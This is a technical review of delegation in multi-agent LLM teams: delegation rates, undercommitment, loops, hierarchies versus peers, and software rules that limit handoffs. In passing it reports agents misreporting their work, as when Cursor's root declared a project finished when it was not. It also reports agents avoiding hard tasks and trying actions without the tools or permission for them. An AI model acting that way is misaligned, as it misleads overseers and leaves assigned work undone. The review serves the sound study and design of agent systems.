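Several studies from 2026 report how often models use subagents. These rates show how readily current models pass work on, but they don't measure undercommitment, because a subagent may do its task well.

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems. Their main prompts neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The open-weight models ranged from 45 runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 for GLM-5.3 and its smaller version. Grok-4.6 delegated in five runs. Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never delegated.

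The zero for Opus 5 probably reflects the software around it. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, this model delegates more readily than earlier ones, and Claude Code can add an instruction about delegation. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that quotes such an instruction, under which Opus 5 must not call subagents unless the user has requested it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models that never delegated in those runs, did delegate in other tests. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), it started between 4 and 20 subagents when working in OpenAI's Codex with a sentence permitting delegation. In 29 of 30 runs, the subagents wrote no code. They may still have done useful reading or checking, so this doesn't show that they undercommitted. In Ding and colleagues' test, the same model delegated on 93.5 percent of the tasks that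 needed no help.

A single delegation rate for a model is therefore not very informative. In another example, *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test on accounting work, reports that Fable 5 used subagents in 89 percent of runs, about twice its rate in the file reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in roughly one run in eight. Heavy delegation did not improve results, so the study attributes it to the models' preferences.

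*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) analysed 354 runs for each of several coding agents and found that they generally created more subagents as tasks got harder. Codex kept its teams small, and its peak number of simultaneous subagents averaged between one and three, depending on the group of tasks.

Everyday use may involve much less delegation than these tests. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 7,244 production sessions in which an agent used at least one tool. Agents created subagents in only 563 of them (7.8 percent) and tended to do so early.

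Ding and colleagues asked whether delegation was appropriate, not just how often it happened. The next table shows how often eight models delegated when they did not need to, and how often they failed to delegate when it would have helped. All eight could choose among the specialist subagents.

| Model | Delegated needlessly | Failed to delegate when useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% |
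| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% |

The models that delegated least when it was unnecessary also failed most often to delegate when it would have helped. This suggests that the models differ mainly in how readily they delegate, and that none is very good at recognizing when delegation is useful. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own delegation plan, its error rates fell to 1.3 and 2.2 percent, so it could follow good delegation decisions that it couldn't reliably make itself.

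The researchers decided which answers counted as correct in this test, and they favoured delegation wherever it allowed parallel work or kept long searches out of the main agent's context. Kimi-K3 missed half of these opportunities to delegate, yet it was the only model that became more accurate, faster and cheaper with subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer tasks with subagents than alone and cost $4.20 more per task.

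### When agents should delegate and don't

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by doing everything themselves, and sometimes this is just as damaging. Yu and colleagues simulated a company in which eleven agents work in six departments, and each can use only the systems its role permits. For instance, a personnel specialist cannot edit the company's code. Every task involves at least two departments, so no agent can finish a task alone.

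The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 percent of the 300 tasks. Yu and colleagues identify delegation as a central source of failure and describe three common errors. Some agents never contacted the colleague they needed. Others left out essential information, such as the text of an article that the colleague had to publish. Still others asked too early, as the developer did with the missing branch. The study gives examples of each error but does not report how often each occurred.

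One indirect result suggests that passing work on makes errors more likely. The agent that maintains the company's knowledge base did its part correctly in 64.4 percent of cases when the task started with it, but in 34.4 percent when the task started with the personnel specialist. Some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, but Yu and colleagues found that earlier agents often omitted the handoff or passed on incomplete instructions.

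One of their examples shows the opposite of the mistake Zhu and colleagues found, in which ReDel agents wrongly concluded that they lacked the right tools. An agent running on Qwen3.5-122B sent an email and created a calendar event, as instructed. It should then have asked the knowledge-base agent to update an article, but it tried to do this itself without the necessary tools.

Current models can follow a clear instruction about delegation. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to use subagents or to work alone. The models used subagents in all 600 runs where they were told to, and in none of the 600 where they were told to work alone. These instructions were short and applied to the whole job. In the simulated company, requests to involve a colleague often appeared among many other steps, which may be why agents overlooked them.

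Agents also reported more of the defects that the researchers had hidden in the files when they had subagents (69.6 percent, compared with 49.9 percent without). An agent that refuses to delegate can therefore miss a lot on a large task, even if it never causes a loop.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well models direct subagents, but it cannot show how often a model fails to delegate, because the main agent is not allowed to use tools or answer the question itself. Another language model graded the main agent's work, and scores were generally lower for combining the subagents' results than for assigning tasks.

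### Whether current models undercommit

No one appears to have published a rate of undercommitment for any model newer than GPT-4o. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation, but their safeguard rejects handoffs of a whole task, so their result doesn't measure how often agents would attempt them.

Most of the other tests could not have revealed the problem. In Ding and colleagues' system, only the main agent can delegate, so each subagent must either do its task or fail. Yu and colleagues allowed chains of delegation up to three levels deep but did not count how many agents passed on a task without working on it.

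A new count would need teams in which subagents can create subagents, and logs that show whether each one did any work. GPT-5.6 Sol would be interesting to test because it readily delegated tasks that needed no help. That could be harmless if its subagents did the work, but it could also produce long chains of delegation if they were copies of the same model with the same tools and instructions.

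## Does putting one agent in charge prevent the loop, and what does it cost?

Putting one agent in charge prevents circular delegation, as long as the leaves really can't give orders. It doesn't stop agents from creating an endless chain of new agents, or a root from reissuing a task that keeps failing. Whether a hierarchy gets more work done depends on the job. In the largest controlled comparison, a root with leaves scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis and 50 percent lower on crafting items in Minecraft. A root can also slow or stop the whole team.

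### Why an order cannot circle in a tree

Suppose a team has a root and three leaves, and the software delivers an order only along an arrow in the command graph. One arrow leads from the root to each leaf, and no arrow leaves a leaf, so a task can be passed on at most once. A task could return to an agent that had already passed it on only if the graph contained a cycle, and this graph has none.

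The same reasoning works for taller trees. Every order goes to an agent in a lower layer, so if we number the layers from 0 at the bottom, a tree whose root is in layer *h* allows at most *h* passes. With one layer of middle managers, for example, a task can be passed twice.

Like a tree, a chain has no circles, but a task can be passed nine times along a chain of ten agents and only once in a team with a root and nine leaves. This is an advantage of the tree if agents tend to pass on whatever they receive.

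Putting one agent in charge limits how often agents can pass a task on, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. A leaf that would have delegated the pickaxe order in a fully connected team might instead craft the pickaxe, as the Minecraft leaf set out to do, reply that it can't, or do nothing. In the last two cases there would still be no pickaxe, but the failure would be easier to find because one known agent would have the task.

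### When the rule is only an instruction

The proof assumes that one agent cannot give another an order unless the diagram has an arrow between them. In the Minecraft study, only prompts kept the leaves from giving orders. Two leaves that ignored their prompts could have passed the pickaxe order back and forth in conversation, even though the diagram showed a tree.

Developers can close most of this gap by withholding the delegation tool from the leaves, as in *SearchSwarm*. If leaves can message each other, developers also have to restrict those messages or ensure that leaves refuse requests from other leaves.

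### When agents can create new agents

The proof also assumes a fixed set of agents. If any agent may create another, the command graph is still a tree at every moment, but it has no permanent bottom layer. An agent in layer 0 can create a child, which raises every layer above the child by one, and the child can do the same.

The chains in the ReDel experiments grew this way. A team like this needs a limit on its depth or a rule about how much of a task an agent may delegate.

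### When the report leads to the same order

The command graph leaves out reports. If we add them, each leaf forms a cycle with the root. The root sends an order, the leaf reports failure, and the root sends the same order again. Removing the reports would break the cycle, but then the root couldn't tell whether it had a pickaxe.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) provides the best measurement of how readily a manager sends work back. In the experiment, teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic working in sequence under a manager. Two teams covered each laptop, and their workers had the same prompts, tools and models. One team's manager could only comment, while the other's could order an agent to redo its work, up to twice per report.

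Managers who could request revisions did so in 32 of the 43 runs. They did so at least twice in 20 runs, and in three of these the software had to block a third request. The median revised draft kept 88 percent of the previous draft's text, and one draft came back unchanged. Writers mostly kept the analysis but softened it with words such as "may" and "could".

Sending work back raised token use by 51.5 percent. It also seems to have made the reports slightly less useful. A panel of five language models rated them 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72 when the manager could only comment. Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports and disagreed with each other, so the difference in quality is less certain than the increase in token use.

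This is a mild form of repeated reassignment, because the drafts were usable and each order named something to fix. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when a check finds a specific fault, such as a missing section. The same rule would help with the pickaxe, because a root that checked the leaf's inventory would find no wood.

### Cursor's move from equals to a hierarchy

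The most detailed account of a team that switched to a hierarchy is Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026), which describes the company's attempts to keep many agents working on one software project for weeks.

The agents started as equals. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the system required an agent to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without locking it at all. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

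Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler rule: a change failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard parts of the project. Work continued for long periods without progress.

Agents left the difficult tasks for somebody else. This wasn't a delegation loop, since nobody gave anyone an order, but the outcome was similar, with a busy team and important work that no agent had started.

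Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could create subplanners for particular areas. Workers completed the tasks without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. In one test, agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code.

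Cursor needed several attempts to get the root right, according to Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*. In the first version, a planner wrote the plan and a lead agent, the executor, assigned the work. The team could move only as fast as its slowest worker, and it couldn't easily change the plan until the next cycle. Cursor therefore let the executor plan as well, and later removed the judge.

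This all-purpose root went to sleep at random, stopped agents that were still running, and did work itself. It refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, failed to merge the workers' changes properly, and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many jobs, including planning, research, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and editing code, merging the results, and deciding when to stop.

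In the final design, the root planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which becomes fully responsible for that part. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Zhu and colleagues had similarly given the root in ReDel no tools for doing the task.

These are a company's reports about its own product, and they include no controlled comparison between a team of equals and a hierarchy. Cursor changed the prompts along with the structure, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the software around them. Some of the early slowdown came from the lock, which a team of equals doesn't need.

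Cursor's SQLite experiment from July 2026 was better controlled, but both versions of the swarm it compared were hierarchies of planners and workers. Lin gave the old and new versions the same task, models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old version saved 68,000 code changes in two hours, about 70 times the new version's rate, and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes. Planners that didn't know about each other's work had built three separate SQL packages. Cursor paused the run before its second hour was up.

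The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Cursor had added shared design documents, a neutral agent to settle conflicting changes, and several kinds of review. The old version shows that a team with a root, planners and workers can still be extremely busy without getting much done. Lin also mentions "runaway spirals" when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the swarm, but doesn't say what form they took, so it's unclear whether they involved delegation.

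### The case for letting every agent delegate

Unlike the Minecraft researchers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let every agent delegate. Their system, FirmHive, described in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, searches for security flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. A single firmware image can contain thousands of files, and one flaw may involve several of them.

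Their main reason is that a root can't determine in advance how many files matter or how many steps it will take to follow a lead. If only the root can delegate, every new lead has to go back to the root, which fills its context window. In FirmHive, an agent that finds a suspicious program can create its own agents to examine the functions inside. As in *SearchSwarm*, the parent receives only the result.

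FirmHive is still a tree. Agents give tasks only to agents they have created, and agents in different branches can't message each other, so circular delegation is impossible. The remaining danger is that agents keep delegating further down the tree, and Zhang and colleagues warn about uncontrolled creation of agents. They require each task to name a particular directory, file or function, and limit each agent to 30 steps.

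They also state a maximum depth of four, but on the hardest task the trees had a median depth of nine and a maximum of ten. Perhaps the limit applies separately to directories and function calls, with file agents in between, which would allow about nine levels.

Some of this depth is deliberate. An agent tracing data through a series of function calls can pass the next call to one new agent, which examines it and passes the following call to another. ReDel's counting rule would misclassify such a chain as undercommitment.

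Zhang and colleagues compared FirmHive with a team in which only the root, called the orchestrator, could delegate, running both on DeepSeek-V3.1. The hardest task was to find complete routes by which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation. The figures are averages per firmware image.

| | Only the root delegates | Every agent can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 2.1 | 36.8 |
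| Reasoning steps | 430 | 5,007 |
| Files opened | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| Hours | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Tokens | 2.06 million | 17.43 million |

FirmHive used more than eight times as many tokens but about half as many per reported flaw. Its reports were also more reliable. The researchers checked samples from all five of their tasks by hand and confirmed 82 percent of FirmHive's findings and 42 percent of the other team's. On the simpler task of finding passwords stored in the firmware, FirmHive's lead was smaller, 10.3 findings to 4.0, and it used slightly more tokens per finding.

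The number of agents doesn't explain the gap. In a separate test on ten firmware images, the team led by an orchestrator created about 150 agents and found 3.3 flaws per image, while FirmHive created about 190 and found 36.8. But FirmHive also had a shared store of findings, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention in describing the other team. They built that team themselves, and the two teams didn't use equal resources. The results are good evidence that FirmHive as a whole works well on large searches, but weaker evidence about how much of its success comes from letting every agent delegate.

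### Controlled comparisons of team structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

The table compares the scores of two kinds of team with that of a single agent. In one kind, a root assigned work to leaves and combined their results, and in the other, peers discussed the task in rounds. A gain of 80.8 percent in the first row means the score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

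| Benchmark | Single agent | Root and leaves | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, the root and leaves did 19.2 percent worse than a single agent. With all six benchmarks weighted equally, the root and leaves averaged about 44 percent and the single agent 45.5 percent.

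Financial analysis suited a team because one agent could study company filings while another read the news, but crafting an item is a short sequence of steps. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it. A team with a root had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third was needed. A team with a root can therefore carry out an order for a pickaxe without any loop and still do worse than one agent working alone.

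The peers in this study debated answers instead of giving each other orders, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when all agents can command each other. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 tasks per setting for software and command-line work, so small differences there are unreliable.

Adding a second layer of planners can make a team perform worse. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four arrangements of agents writing research proposals together. In the "star", which we have called a root with leaves, one planner assigns tasks to all the other agents. The "tree" adds a second layer of planners. The tree scored lowest on both proposal quality and coordination, and used a lot of tokens. The fully connected graph did best overall, with the star close behind it on proposal quality. The study used older models such as GPT-4o-mini, and a language model graded the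 results.

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results in favour of hierarchy. They arranged agents like a company, with executives to plan, workers to answer and review, and a final layer to check the output. They compared this with the same kinds of agents working as equals on three sets of reading and reasoning questions. With GPT-5 mini, the company scored 69.0, compared with 50.3 for the equals, on questions that require combining several facts. On a reading test in which some questions have no answer, it scored 63.4, compared with 28.8.

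The company did less well on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. It slightly beat the equals with GPT-5 mini but scored lower than them with the other two models (59.5 versus 69.0 percent with GPT-OSS-120B, and 34.0 versus 37.4 percent with Llama 3.1 8B). It used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens in every comparison. Part of this saving may have come from letting the executives, but not the equals, decide how many agents to use, since the executives could skip the reviewer and the specialist on easy questions.

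Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchies help when the manager can easily check an answer, as in these question sets, and hurt when it can only offer an opinion, as with their business reports. This explanation fits both experiments, but Kim and colleagues' results show that it also matters whether the job splits into separate parts.

Small differences between team structures may be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of coordinating agents on customer-service tasks and found no detectable benefit from either. Because it had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs, it went on to examine how much results vary between runs when nothing important has changed. An advantage of 5.6 percent for peers on office tasks may therefore be chance, but a gain of 80.8 percent is too large to dismiss as chance.

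None of these comparisons counted delegation loops, so a developer can use them to judge whether a hierarchy is likely to do a job well, but not how many loops it prevented.

### The price of having a root

A root can become a bottleneck because every result passes through it. A single root with 100 workers has to read 100 reports. If ten subplanners each manage ten workers, no planner reads more than ten. Cursor's browser team worked roughly like this. A screenshot published by the software developer Simon Willison shows nine planners with 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner.

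Other central roles can also become bottlenecks. Cursor once had an "integrator" agent that checked and combined the work of hundreds of workers, and all of that work had to wait for the integrator. Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team of peers took 26.1, and a team with a root took 27.7. Most of the extra turns therefore came from working as a team rather than from the hierarchy.

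The root is also a single point of failure. If one of 100 workers stops, the team loses about one percent of its capacity. If the root stops assigning tasks or wrongly declares the job finished, as Cursor's executor did, the workers soon have nothing to do. In Cursor's final design, a planner that considers its work finished still receives reports from its workers and can start planning again.

One response is to use the best available model as the root. Chen and colleagues did this in Minecraft, and Cursor has done it since. Rebuilding SQLite cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheaper model as the workers, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything. Lin reports similar quality. But a good plan doesn't always make up for leaves that can't carry it out. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with strong leaves and a weaker root did better than teams with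 the reverse.

Information can also get lost between levels, because every order and every report is a summary. Suppose, for illustration, that each level preserves 90 percent of the details that matter. Two levels would preserve 81 percent and four levels about 66 percent. This problem affects how developers design their teams. Cursor's workers include concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan in their reports, and FirmHive's shared store lets an agent learn what other branches have found.

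The available measurements suggest that a team with one level of leaves loses less information than we might expect. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents failed to use information that the team had already established. The error rate was 8.3 percent with a root, 11.2 percent among peers, and between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for a single agent. A root that combines reports can apparently recover more information than the summaries leave out. But their teams had only one level below the root, so the result may not hold for trees with more levels, like Cursor's.

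## Which rules make an agent do the work or hand on less of it?

The simplest and most dependable rule is to take the delegation tool away from leaf agents. Other rules let an agent delegate but limit what it can hand on. Software can refuse instructions identical to those the agent received, require the agent to keep part of the work, or refuse a task that an agent further up the chain already holds. These checks are easier to get round, because a program can't easily tell whether two differently worded instructions describe the same task. None of these rules stops a root from reissuing an order that keeps failing.

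### Taking the delegation tool away

If a developer doesn't give an agent the delegation tool, the model can still write that someone else should craft the pickaxe, but the software won't deliver the order or create an agent. Withholding the tool is a much firmer limit than the prompt that told the Minecraft leaves to do their own work, which a leaf could have ignored.

In the CrewAI framework, the allow_delegation setting controls whether an agent can delegate. Turning it on gives the agent one tool for assigning a task to a coworker and another for asking a coworker a question. To fix delegation loops, CrewAI's documentation page *Collaboration* recommends turning the setting on for the manager and off for the specialists. Developers can also add guidelines to an agent's "backstory", which is part of its prompt, such as an instruction to delegate research to the research analyst. Guidelines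 may improve the agent's choices, but they don't remove its delegation tools.

Turning the switch off also removes the tool for asking questions. One of the page's examples turns it on for a researcher, a writer and an editor, so all three can give one another orders, as the agents in the Minecraft loop could.

*λ_A* (2026), which develops a mathematical language for describing agents, examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub. It lists turning off allow_delegation among six ways that agent frameworks end a run. But turning it off only stops an agent from delegating tasks, and the agent can still repeat a failing step forever.

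### Who can delegate by default

CrewAI now leaves delegation off unless a developer turns it on. Hermes Agent, a program from Nous Research, also restricts delegation by default. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, every subagent is a leaf unless its parent requests an "orchestrator", and the software blocks the delegation tool for leaves. Even an orchestrator can't delegate until the user raises the default depth limit. Another setting makes every subagent a leaf, whatever its parent requests.

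Hermes subagents also can't ask the user questions or schedule work for later, which removes two other ways to put off a task.

Claude Code now lets subagents create their own subagents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, announced the change on June 9, 2026, with a maximum depth of five, according to a guide by Kno2gether. Anthropic's documentation still described this as impossible at the time. The default limit is now three layers below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. At the last layer, a subagent doesn't get the Agent tool, which creates subagents, so it has to do the work itself. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits its parent's conversation, still has the tool on its list there but gets an error if it tries to use it.

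OpenClaw, another agent program, allows more nesting. According to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can delegate until they reach depth five, where they lose the tools for creating and managing other subagents.

| Program | Can a subagent or worker delegate by default? | How to make it a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | No | Keep the default |
| Hermes Agent | No | Keep the default |
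| Claude Code | Yes, in the first two layers below the main conversation | Leave Agent off its list of tools |
| OpenClaw | Yes, down to depth 4 | Lower the depth limit |

Anthropic illustrates the use of permissive defaults with a reviewer that creates a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. But developers who want leaves in Claude Code or OpenClaw now have to configure them explicitly.

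### How a leaf can still pass work on

A developer can easily mistake an agent for a leaf. In Claude Code, a subagent whose definition has no list of tools inherits every tool available to subagents, including Agent if it is above the depth limit in the tree. In the definition of an agent that runs the main conversation, the entry Agent(worker) allows only subagents of the type "worker". In a subagent's definition, the software ignores the part in parentheses, so the same entry lets the subagent create any type.

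An agent without the delegation tool may still be able to delegate in other ways. Claude Code's background subagents keep a messaging tool called SendMessage, and a subagent with this tool starts with a list of any other named agents in the session. It could therefore ask one of them to craft the pickaxe without using the Agent tool. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to start another agent as an ordinary program. To make an agent a true leaf, a developer has to check every tool that could reach another agent.

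Letta's *The hierarchical teams pattern*, a guide for a platform whose agents have long-term memory, describes an example team with an executive, two managers and four workers. As a hard rule, the workers have no tools for contacting other agents, though they can save and search shared notes. Their prompts also include an instruction to complete tasks immediately and make reasonable assumptions where details are missing.

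The managers are less restricted. Each has a tool that sends a message to every agent with certain tags, such as "worker" and "engineering". Their prompts specify which tags to use, but no software rule in the example limits their choice. The engineering manager could send a task to the marketing manager, which could send it back. Letta limits how often each agent may use the tool in one step and warns that, without such limits, agents may message each other continuously.

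A stricter system would check each order against the command graph. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' permissions, requires explicit rules for which types of agent may delegate to which. If the rules covered "manager to worker" but not "manager to manager", the software would reject the exchange between the two managers.

A leaf without the delegation tool can't split a task that turns out to be too large, so it must either attempt the whole task or report that it can't do it. This is why FirmHive lets every agent delegate when searching firmware for security flaws.

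### Refusing identical instructions

Zhu and colleagues explain that when an agent tries to create a child, ReDel's software by default compares the new instructions with those the agent received. If they are the same, the software creates no child and returns an instruction for the agent to attempt the task itself or break it into smaller pieces before delegating again.

A rule that stops a parent from copying its own instructions to a child doesn't stop it from passing on the whole task in different words. If agent A receives "craft a wooden pickaxe" and tries to pass on exactly those words, the software rejects the order. If A instead writes "make one pickaxe out of wood", the order goes through, even though A has kept none of the work.

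The next agent, B, received "make one pickaxe out of wood", so it can tell C to "craft a wooden pickaxe". A received the same words, but the software compares them only with the instructions B received. The agents can therefore delegate the task endlessly by alternating between the two wordings.

Comparing each order with the instructions of every agent higher in the chain would prevent this alternation, but it would still allow new paraphrases. An order with ten places where either of two words would fit can be written in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

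The check can also reject a sensible handoff. In the FanOutQA experiment, the root received only a question and had no tools for answering it. It could reasonably have given the whole question to a child that had the tools, but the rule as described would make the root reword it first. In the WebArena experiment, the root received an objective along with a web page's contents and address, so sending a child only the objective would have changed the text enough to pass the check.

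Zhu and colleagues introduced the check as an early measure against undercommitment and acknowledge that some still occurred. Their experiments used one of the delegation methods that include the check by default, so the failure rates they report were probably measured with it in place. They didn't run the same tasks without the check, so we don't know how many handoffs it prevented.

A developer could use a language model to compare meanings instead of words. That would catch simple paraphrases, but the model would have to distinguish a repeated task from a similar one. For example, "craft a wooden pickaxe" is worded much like "craft a wooden axe", which is a different task. It is also worded much like "craft the wooden pickaxe from the planks in the chest", which may be the same task or only its last step.

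### Requiring an agent to keep part of the work

Ehrlich and Blackman try to make each task smaller as it moves down the chain. LCM, their memory system for coding agents, includes a safeguard they call a "scope-reduction invariant". To create another subagent, a subagent must fill in two extra fields. The delegated_scope field describes the work it is handing on, and kept_work describes the work it will still do itself. If the subagent can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly.

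A subagent is told to make a wooden pickaxe and has nothing in its inventory. The job takes five steps: gather logs, turn them into planks, make sticks, build a crafting table and craft the pickaxe. If the subagent tries to delegate all five, the software rejects the call. If it delegates gathering the logs and keeps the crafting, the software accepts the call and the new agent has a smaller job.

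The rule exempts the root, agents that can only read files, and any call that splits a job into two or more parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman believe that the rule guarantees that nested delegation will end, and that LCM therefore needs no depth limit.

### Why a shrinking task has to run out

Their argument relies on well-founded recursion. A process that calls itself is well-founded if every call lowers some quantity that can't fall forever. The number of remaining steps is such a quantity because it is a whole number that can't go below zero.

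In symbols, let μ(*t*) be the number of steps in task *t*. Suppose that whenever an agent with task *t* delegates task *t*′, the software ensures that

μ(*t*′) ≤ μ(*t*) − 1.

Suppose also that no agent can delegate a task with no steps. If the first subagent has five steps, the next has at most four, then three, two and one. The agent with one step must keep it, so it cannot delegate. In general, if the first subagent has *m* steps, at most *m* − 1 further delegations can follow, regardless of how the models behave.

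Requiring each agent to hand on less work than it received guarantees that delegation ends only if each agent must also keep a minimum amount, such as one step or one file. Without that minimum, each agent could keep 1 percent of the work it received. About 37 percent would then remain after 100 handoffs, and the amount would never reach zero.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives a simple proof of this kind for a loop in which a critic reviews a series of drafts. A counter rises by one each round, and the loop always stops when the counter reaches a fixed maximum. The falling quantity is the number of rounds left. The software keeps the count, so the proof holds however bad the drafts are.

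Giving software control over how a job is divided can also guarantee that the job ends. Recursive language models handle a long text by writing code that processes it in pieces, often by calling a model again on each piece. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, 2026) replaces this free-form code with a fixed set of operations that are guaranteed to end. The new method did better in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four long-text tasks, so the guarantee didn't generally reduce accuracy. But a program can measure the length of a text much more easily than how much responsibility an agent has kept.

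### Where the guarantee breaks

Ehrlich and Blackman rely on the model to describe the work it keeps, so the quantity that is supposed to fall depends partly on the model's own account. They don't explain how the software judges that account. If the software rejects only an empty field, almost any sentence will pass. If another model judges the account, it may catch many bad answers, but it can also make mistakes, so the chain of delegation is no longer certain to end.

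An agent that answers "review the result" still hands on the whole task. Suppose the subagent delegates "craft a wooden pickaxe" and says it will check the pickaxe afterwards. Checking is real work and may be useful, but it wasn't one of the five steps, so the next agent receives all five and can do the same. If every agent in the chain does this, they all wait to check the pickaxe and none of them makes it.

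An agent receives work *R*, delegates *D* and keeps *K*. For the chain of delegation to end, *D* must be smaller than *R*, but the software checks only that *K* isn't empty. That check is enough if *D* and *K* are separate parts of *R*. If the agent keeps only "review the result", though, *K* is new work and *D* can still be all of *R*.

The exemption for the root matters little because it allows only one extra handoff of the whole task. The exemption for read-only agents is harmless because they can't create subagents. The exemption for parallel tasks is more serious because each sibling might split its own task again, although Ehrlich and Blackman argue that tasks given to siblings don't form a nested chain. If every agent could make a parallel call and gave the whole pickaxe order to two others, there would be 1,024 agents in the tenth layer below the first, and none of them would have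 had to say what work it was keeping.

LCM also has a tool, agentic_map, that starts a subagent for each item in a list, and these subagents can use the tool themselves. Ehrlich and Blackman have seen no endless recursion here either, and suggest this is because each level works on a smaller unit. That is plausible for a list of repositories that leads to lists of files. But this explanation describes how agents have used the tool so far, and the software doesn't require each level to work on a smaller unit.

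### What the LCM tests can show

Ehrlich and Blackman report no excessive or runaway delegation in their evaluation and conclude that the rule is sufficient in practice. But they designed the evaluation to test memory. They used part of OOLONG, a benchmark for finding and combining information in long texts. In one task, the agent had to count how many of 3,182 questions belonged to a certain category.

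Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, beat Claude Code on long texts at every length from 32,000 tokens to a million. They credit a tool that Volt could use to send each question to a model in a single call. The model has no tools in these calls, so it can't delegate. This kind of task also gives agents little reason to build long chains of delegation.

They didn't test Volt without the rule or report how often the software rejected a call, so we can't tell whether the rule prevented many loops or no subagent ever tried to hand on its whole task. The comparison with Claude Code doesn't help either, because they used version 2.1.4, which came out well before Claude Code's subagents could create subagents of their own.

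A better test would use web tasks like those on which ReDel's agents often seemed to undercommit. Researchers could run the same agents with and without the rule, then check whether each agent did the work it said it would keep. The check is needed because an agent can satisfy the rule by naming a sensible piece of work to keep, then not do it.

### Measuring the task in software

The rule would be stronger if software, not the model, recorded what a task contains. Suppose a subagent has to review 40 named files. The software could let it delegate only some of those files, never all 40. Each new subagent would then have at least one file fewer than its parent, so a chain could contain at most 39 further delegations, or five if each agent handed on at most half its files.

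The same condition would have to apply to parallel calls. An agent with 40 files could give 20 to each of two children, since each set is smaller than the original, but it couldn't give all 40 to each.

This approach works less well when nobody can list the work in advance. A bug may turn out to involve files outside the original set, and an agent following data through a program may need to hand on the next function it finds. FirmHive requires each task to name a directory, file or function. This makes the task definite but doesn't force it to shrink, because the next function isn't part of the last one. For such work, the developer needs a different quantity that falls with each handoff, or a fixed limit on depth.

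### Refusing a task that an agent above already holds

Another possible rule is an ancestry check, in which the software checks further up the chain. The software would record who holds each task and who assigned it. When an agent tried to delegate a task, the software would follow the record back to the root and refuse the delegation if any agent on the way already held the same task.

In the Minecraft loop, this check would have stopped agent 2 from sending the pickaxe order back to agent 1, which already had the task. Agent 2 would then have had to make the pickaxes or report that it couldn't. A team of *n* existing agents could pass a task on at most *n* − 1 times.

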